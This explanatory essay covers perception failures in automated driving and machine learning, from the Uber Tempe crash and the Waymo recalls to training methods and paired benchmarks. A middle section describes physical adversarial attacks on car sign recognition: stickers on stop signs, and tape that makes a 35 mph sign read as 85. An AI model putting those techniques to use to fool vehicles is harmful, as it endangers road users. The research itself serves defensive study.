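On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also gives an unusually detailed record of what the software did.

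The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class, such as driving along a lane, and from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the history. That left it with only one position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed, so it often predicted that the object would stay where it was.

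| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
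| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. She was the same person crossing the same road throughout, so a new label should not have changed where the software expected her to go. But each new label removed the evidence that she was moving. This resembles a sensitivity error in one part of the system causing an invariance error in the next. The path prediction reacted to irrelevant label changes and, for about four seconds, missed her movement across the road.

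A gap in the design made this worse, and no choice of threshold would have filled it. The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it assigned them no goal. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

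After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone might not have helped much. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, it slows a car by only about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds. Volvo's emergency braking had no such restriction, but Uber's software switched it off whenever it was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and estimated that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulated car still avoided her in 17 cases and slowed to below 10 mph in the other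 three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, Uber's limits on braking seem to have mattered at least as much as the delay.

Uber later made both kinds of repair. It made the car readier to respond by removing the delay, allowing braking to build up four times as fast, and letting the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, which should help the software tell real hazards from harmless objects. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

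Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This is encouraging, because a lower threshold on its own should produce more of them. But by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where unnecessary braking is probably rarer and certainly less dangerous.

### Parked vehicles and phantom braking

Some driver-assistance systems have deliberately discounted stationary objects. Radar measures how fast the distance to an object is shrinking, and a parked truck, a bridge and a sign above the road all approach a moving car at the car's own speed. Older automotive radars also measured height poorly, so they struggled to tell an object in the lane from one above it. Nearly all stationary objects that a car detects are harmless, so the threshold rule requires strong evidence before the car brakes for one. A moving vehicle ahead is much easier to distinguish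 from the background.

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver assistance system was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California. When that vehicle changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated into a fire truck parked in the lane ahead. Tesla had warned in its manual that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle in front moves out of the way. As in Tempe, the design relied on a person to catch what the system missed. The NTSB found that the driver was inattentive and depended too much on Autopilot.

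Even with the technology of that time, driving systems didn't have to ignore stationary vehicles. According to the NTSB, the emergency braking on the 2017 Volvo could prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at speed differences of up to 31 mph, and make collisions above that less severe. Higher speeds are harder because the car has to start braking from further away, based on weaker evidence, and because unnecessary braking is more dangerous.

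Systems that respond more readily produce complaints about false alarms instead. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking, often called phantom braking, in cars using driver assistance. At the time, NHTSA knew of no resulting crashes or injuries.

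We can't determine from these records whether Tesla had set its threshold badly. Many drivers never complain, and some of the braking may have been a response to something real. To estimate a false-alarm rate, we would need to know how many harmless objects the cars passed without braking, and to estimate a miss rate, how many real hazards they met. We would need both rates to judge how well the cars distinguished hazards from harmless objects.

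### Altered road signs

An attacker can cause either a false alarm or a missed hazard by altering road signs. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate.

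Missing a stop sign because it has stickers on it is a sensitivity error, since it is still a stop sign. The result is a missed hazard, so a car can fail to stop because it reacts too much to small changes, as well as because it ignores too much. Misleading words can have a similar effect on driving decisions by vision-language models, as in the street scene described earlier.

Newer cars have resisted most of these attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular models from 2023 and 2024. They recreated three published methods for hiding signs, including RP2, from Eykholt's group. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available sign detectors. They then drove each car towards stop signs or 25 mph signs.

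Of the 30 combinations of attack method, detector, car and sign, 28 had no effect in any of three attempts. The other two worked every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on models the attacker couldn't inspect.

One possible reason is that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. A sign detected for as little as one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car passed the sign's position. Uber's software did the opposite when it dropped an object's history.

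If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attacker will find it harder to hide a real sign but easier to make the car see a fake one. Suppose the car gets five chances to detect a sign, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working each time. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In practice, successive views of a sign look much alike, so the chances aren't fully independent and the gap between the two probabilities would be smaller.

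When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory in this way, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

Differences between the cars' detectors must also have affected the results on real cars, because memory alone can't explain them. Of the two cars that could recognise stop signs, the stickers fooled the one with the memory, while the one without it resisted every attack.

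The tests also took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph. A car moving that slowly has many chances to detect a sign, so hiding one might be easier at normal speeds. The researchers tested only sign-hiding attacks on the real cars, although their analysis suggests that fake signs are the greater risk.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has issued a series of recalls since late 2025. For each recall, the manufacturer must send the regulator a report describing the defect. These reports are short and come from the company, but they often show whether a car failed to recognise something or recognised it and then made a bad decision.

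In Waymo's school-bus recall, the cars detected the buses but made bad decisions about when to move. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they stopped or slowed for buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on too early. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, they sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way and should move, so the rule against blocking buses wrongly took priority. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

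In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The car noticed the water but responded too weakly. The report doesn't explain why. The car may have needed more certainty before stopping, or its rules may have treated slowing as enough. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

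Closed freeway lanes come closest to a real case of missed input. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents:

- In Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on six occasions. The report states that they did not recognise the signs.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. The stated cause is that the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

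The first group therefore consists of recognition failures. The second could consist of recognition failures, planning failures, or both, and the report gives no breakdown.

Waymo's software update in June addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Under the threshold rule, slowing down takes less evidence to justify than stopping, because an unnecessary slowdown does less harm than an unnecessary stop. If it does a tenth as much harm, and slowing down prevents most of the harm that stopping would, the likelihood ratio needed in the earlier example drops from 10 to about 1.

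The problem came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and on 9 November three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*; Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo had updated its software on 6 November, but the stated aim was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests that the update was meant more to keep cars away from closures than to help them recognise closures.

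California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that it did so because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite restrictions and fixes after the incidents in May. The department cited three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a car that appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

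The recall that followed covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. Wilkins quotes the official description of the defect, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition was at least part of the problem. No published cause shows whether the car in the highway patrol incident failed to recognize what the patrol was doing or recognized it and passed anyway. The same uncertainty applies to a second recall on the same day, for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

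Waymo said the incidents near Burlingame caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company has also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluates the cars' performance.

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than this list of recalls. Rivers notes the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's figure of 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries.

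A car could be much safer than people overall and still be worse at recognising a closed lane, because crash rates average over all driving, and most driving doesn't involve closed lanes, floods or police directing traffic. The recent closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they wouldn't count towards crash rates, even though the workers behind the cones were clearly at risk.

To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers at closed lanes, we would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly and how often people drive into them. We would also want to know how often the cars slow down or change route for closures that aren't there. If fewer cars drive into construction zones after the next update, we could use that rate to tell whether they have become better at recognising closures or just more cautious.

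## Training and testing with both kinds of change

The general remedy for both errors is to train a model on pairs of inputs, some where its response should stay the same and some where it should change. Balanced Adversarial Training did this with synonyms and antonyms, and RIO-Bench's balanced training did it with questions about objects and about writing. Robot simulators suit this method because software can move one object or replace a tabletop without changing anything else. A robot that responds wrongly also fails at its task.

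### A robot that should follow the object and ignore the table

*What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind called PAIR-VLA. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In the experiments, a simulated robot has to pick up a named object and put it on a plate, with distractor objects nearby. Standard training uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they lead to success. But the model learns little from success or failure about which parts of the image mattered.

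PAIR-VLA therefore makes two altered versions of each camera image:

- **Harmless change (o_same):** software cuts out the robot, the target and the plate and pastes them onto an empty table with a different surface, so the distractors disappear.
- **Relevant change (o_moved):** the simulator shifts and rotates the target object.

For an image o and an instruction l, the model π gives a probability distribution over actions. The method compares two such distributions, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q), which is the average of log[p(a)/q(a)] over actions a drawn from p. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The two added losses are averages over the training images:

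L_inv = average of D(π(· | o, l) ‖ π(· | o_same, l))

L_sens = −average of min(c, D(π(· | o, l) ‖ π(· | o_moved, l)))

Training minimises L_PPO + α L_inv + β L_sens, where α and β are weights. L_inv penalises the robot for acting differently when only the background has changed. L_sens contains a minus sign, so it rewards the robot for acting differently when the target has moved.

The cap c limits that reward. Without it, the loss could keep falling as the two sets of actions moved further apart, until the reward for separating them outweighed the reward for completing the task. For the robot model π0.5, c was 0.08. If an action were a single number from a normal distribution, the divergence would reach 0.08 once the two averages were 0.4 standard deviations apart, and moving them further apart would not increase the reward.

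Peng and colleagues tested π0.5 under four conditions that it had not met in training:

| Training | New table surface | New lighting | Moved target | More distractors | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO only | 63.54% | 28.54% | 56.46% | 36.46% | 46.25% |
| With invariance term | 72.92% | 44.58% | 67.92% | 50.00% | 58.86% |
| With sensitivity term | 63.96% | 33.54% | 53.33% | 41.10% | 47.98% |
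| With both | 80.21% | 51.67% | 69.38% | 50.21% | 62.87% |

Most of the gain came from the invariance term, which also raised success on moved targets by 11 points. Learning to ignore the table made this robot better at following the object, whereas robustness training made digit classifiers worse at detecting relevant changes. A likely reason is that the pasted images keep only the robot, the target and the plate, so the robot has to base its actions on those.

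The sensitivity term alone lowered success on moved targets from 56.46% to 53.33%. Each figure comes from 384 attempts, so the three-point difference could be chance. Still, there is little reason to expect this term to help on its own, because it requires only that the actions differ, not that they be correct. If the target moves to the left, a robot that reaches too far to the right satisfies the term just as well as one that reaches to the left. The robot never acts in the altered scene, so training never tests whether the different action would work. Training also holds the actions for the altered image fixed and adjusts those for the original image, even though the original actions may already have been correct.

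Adding the sensitivity term to the invariance term raised average success by another 4 points. Nearly all of this gain came from new table surfaces and new lighting, while success on moved targets rose by only 1.5 points. So there is little evidence that the combination helps by making the robot respond better to relevant changes.

The full method also raised the average success rate of a second model, OpenVLA, from 77.90% to 87.00%. All the tests took place in a simulator, which supplied exact outlines of every object. A real robot would have to estimate those outlines.

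### Charts with the evidence kept or removed

PAIR-VLA adapts Bi-directional Perceptual Shaping (BiPS), an earlier method for training models to answer questions about images. *See Less, See Right* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used BiPS to train the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on charts drawn by code. For each question, a language model edited the code to produce two versions of the chart. One kept only the elements needed to answer the question, and the other lacked the key evidence but kept the axes and legend.

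The losses resemble those of PAIR-VLA, except that both have a cap. Training first makes the model's answers to the full chart similar to its answers to the reduced one. In a second stage, it makes them different from its answers to the chart without the evidence. These are the scores on three sets of chart questions:

| Training | CharXiv | ECD | ChartMuseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.3 | 35.6 | 30.8 |
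| With consistency term | 47.2 | 36.3 | 31.3 |
| With separation term | 47.7 | 38.3 | 31.8 |
| Both terms, at the same time | 46.4 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Both terms, in two stages | 49.4 | 39.9 | 33.5 |

Here the separation term helped on its own, slightly more than the consistency term did. The difference may come from what the model moves away from. Without the evidence, a model can only guess from the wording and the rest of the chart, so moving away from that guess often means relying more on the evidence. But a robot's action for a moved target isn't a guess, and it may be close to the right action for the original position.

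Using both terms at once did worse on CharXiv than using either alone, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the terms pulling the model in competing directions. PAIR-VLA applied both at once without this problem, so the two-stage schedule may not matter for every model. Precise edits seem to matter, because when Zhang and colleagues covered a random 60% of each image instead of removing the evidence, the CharXiv score fell from 49.4 to 44.8, about the same as with ordinary training.

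These scores come from single charts, so they don't measure whether the model would change its answer if a line on the chart moved. The training doesn't directly teach this either, because removing the evidence from a chart doesn't give the model a new right answer to learn.

### Rewarding the right answer to both images

A more direct approach is to give each altered input its own correct answer. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, did this with computer-drawn plots of labelled points. In one example, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is at (−1, −1) in the original plot and (6, −1) in the altered one, so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6. In other pairs, the alteration changes which point is lowest or doesn't affect the answer. The model gets a reward for each correct answer, but none merely for responding differently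 to the two plots.

Training raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters on such questions from 42.5% to 87.5% for plots with 20 points, although the training plots had only 8 or 12 points. Training on blank grey images with the same questions and rewards produced almost none of this gain.

The pairs helped much less when the model could avoid looking at them. In one comparison, Ye and colleagues added a caption that the model could read the answer from. The model earned nearly full reward during training, but its accuracy on test plots without captions rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points when it trained without captions.

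Training only on plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When plots made up a third of the training data, accuracy on ordinary questions was 51.9%, and the model kept more than 80% of the improvement on plots. The paper gives no separate score for the pairs whose answer should stay the same, so we can't calculate how often the trained model changed its answer unnecessarily.

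### Changes that nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that someone must still specify which changes matter. A developer might list moved objects and new tabletops but omit a hand in the robot's path. Worse, training on an incomplete list can teach a model to treat everything else as irrelevant.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this happens. Suppose a text says that two children are eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from it, while "The two children are drinking something" contradicts it. If a model trains on both sentences, "eating" and "drinking" predict the label, but "two" appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict either. The model can then learn to ignore the number and miss a change from "two" to "three".

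The same mechanism makes such pairs useful, because it also removes misleading clues that the editor left unchanged. The training data doesn't indicate which unedited words are misleading clues and which are evidence. In a simplified mathematical model, Joshi and He prove that editing only some of the relevant features can give a larger error than not editing at all. Under their assumptions, this happens whenever the edited features account for less than about 77% of the relevant signal, measured by its squared strength.

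They then trained RoBERTa on pairs with one kind of edit at a time and tested it on several kinds. Each training set had 1,400 examples.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed quantities | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
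| Pairs with replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words improved accuracy on inserted words but cut it by 14 points on negations. Training on replaced phrases, a broader kind of edit, did less harm. Training on edits doesn't always do harm. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words gave better accuracy than training on ordinary examples for all five kinds of edit tested. For a training set of the same size, training on more kinds of edit also gave better accuracy on a different dataset.

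The problem remains when a program chooses the edits. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) show in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that pairs may fail to teach the intended invariance if the system that makes them has to guess the context of each input. BiPS depends on a similar judgement, because a language model decides which parts of a chart are relevant.

A developer doesn't need to list every harmless change. The best evidence is that PAIR-VLA raised success under new lighting from 28.54% to 51.67%, even though lighting never varied in training. The robot still failed about half the time. In a separate experiment, the harmless pairs showed the same scene from different camera angles of up to 20 degrees. At 28 degrees, beyond that range, success was 32.92%, compared with 20.63% for standard training.

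The transfer to new lighting answers only part of the objection, because lighting and camera angle are both harmless changes and the objection is most serious for relevant ones. The invariance term trains the robot to act the same whether or not the distractors are there, but ignoring a distractor is a mistake if it stands between the gripper and the target. Peng and colleagues did not test this case.

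Another option is to train a model to keep the details that help predict what happens next. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Future for Action*, compress the camera image into a small set of numbers, which is all the visual information the robot's controller receives. Training makes these numbers predict how the scene will develop, which favors keeping details that affect the outcome. The robot succeeded in 87.3% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a test under conditions that differ from training, compared with 48.1% for the model it was based on.

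This avoids having to list changes, but developers must still choose what the model should predict. Gu and colleagues compared three ways of representing a scene and found that the representation whose future was easiest to predict gave the least information about the right action.

### Tests in both directions

Tests, like training, cover only the changes that someone thought to include, but they can at least include both changes that should affect the answer and changes that shouldn't. The CheckList method in *Beyond Accuracy* uses the same kind of edit to test both. In its tests of models that detect duplicate questions, replacing a person's name in both questions should leave the answer unchanged, while replacing it in only one means the questions are not duplicates. BERT failed 11.8% of the tests that changed the name in both questions and 35.1% of those that changed it in one, and RoBERTa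 failed 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models had about 91% accuracy on the standard test.

Some directional tests are too weak to catch invariance errors. One adds "You are lame." to a message sent to an airline and counts a failure only if the model then rates the message as clearly more positive, so a model that ignores the added sentence passes. A stricter test would require the rating to fall, at least for messages that weren't already rated as negative as possible.

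Contrast sets are stricter because each edited example has its own correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test examples, usually changing the correct answer. The experts did not choose edits to fool a particular model. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

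On film reviews, the model's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got 77.8% of the sets entirely right. People did almost equally well on both (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't simply harder. On a task about pairs of photographs, the scores were 76.4%, 61.1% and 30.1%. These sets contain about three examples each, so a model with those accuracies and independent errors would get about 29% of them entirely right, close to the actual score. Whole-set scores therefore aren't comparable between sets of different sizes.

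Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't confirm that it has none. Without harmless edits as controls, contrast sets also can't expose a model that responds to any edit.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, included such controls. Their benchmark has 687 pairs of images, each with one question whose answer differs between the two. For five models, they also made edits of the same size in parts of the image that didn't affect the answer. These are the results, with the d-prime for each model:

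| Model | Changed answer, relevant edit | Changed answer, irrelevant edit | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% | 3.80 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% | 1.55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% | 1.13 |

GPT-5-mini responded to more of the relevant edits than three of the other four models, so it would have ranked second without the controls. But it was the worst of the five at telling relevant edits from irrelevant ones.

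For models that give graded scores, the scale of the scores also matters. In Lee's caption test, halving all of a model's scores would halve both the shift after a paraphrase and the drop after a wrong detail. The smaller shift after a paraphrase would look like an improvement, even though the model was no better at telling the two kinds of change apart. Comparing the shift with the drop avoids this mistake.

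### Scoring pairs

Even with the right test pairs, averaging over all the answers can hide invariance errors. Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs of questions, where the second image in each pair requires a different answer:

| | Both right | One right | Neither right | Average accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 70% | 40% |
| Model B | 65 | 10 | 25 | 70% | 65% |

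Both models give 140 right answers out of 200. Paired accuracy counts only the pairs with two right answers, so it separates the models clearly. Model A may be giving the familiar answer to both images in 60 of the pairs. If so, Model A would score 100% on a test with only the original images, while Model B could score at most 75%.

Ye and colleagues write the score as

paired accuracy = (1/N) Σ C_a × C_b

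where N is the number of pairs, and C_a and C_b are 1 if the model answers the first and second image correctly and 0 otherwise. If the question is the same for both images, a model that ignores them and always gives its most likely answer must be wrong about at least one, so its paired accuracy is zero. On average accuracy, it could score up to 50%.

The two scores can also rank real models differently. In VisualFLIP, GLM-4.6V answered 57.1% of the images correctly and Kimi K2.6 answered 54.8%, but Kimi had the higher paired accuracy, 41.6% against 38.7%. Zhu and colleagues also report that, among pairs where the model got at least one image right, GLM-4.6V repeated its answer for both images in 26.6% of pairs and Kimi in 2.9%. GLM-4.6V therefore made many more invariance errors, while Kimi's mistakes were mostly of other kinds. Blank answers don't count as repeats, so Kimi's low figure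 could partly come from questions it didn't finish answering.

How researchers present the pairs can also affect accuracy. The figures above come from asking about each image separately. When Qwen3.6-Plus saw both images in the same conversation, its paired accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, and it often repeated its first answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy barely changed.

Paired scoring doesn't protect against every shortcut. If the two questions in a pair differ, their wording can give away the answers. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a set of counting questions where a model could solve 78.7% of the pairs without looking at the images, by answering "yes" only when the question asks about the number one.

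When a change is harmless, the answers before and after it can agree and both be wrong. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) therefore reports consistent, correct pairs separately from consistent, wrong ones. Tests of sycophancy similarly need to separate correct cues from wrong ones.

A fuller test would use three versions of each input: the original, a harmless edit and a relevant edit of similar size. It would measure accuracy on each version and how often the model gets all three right. It should also include kinds of change that were absent from training. Peng and colleagues tested one such harmless change by altering the lighting. The matching test for a relevant change would put an obstacle between the robot and its target and check whether the robot goes around it.
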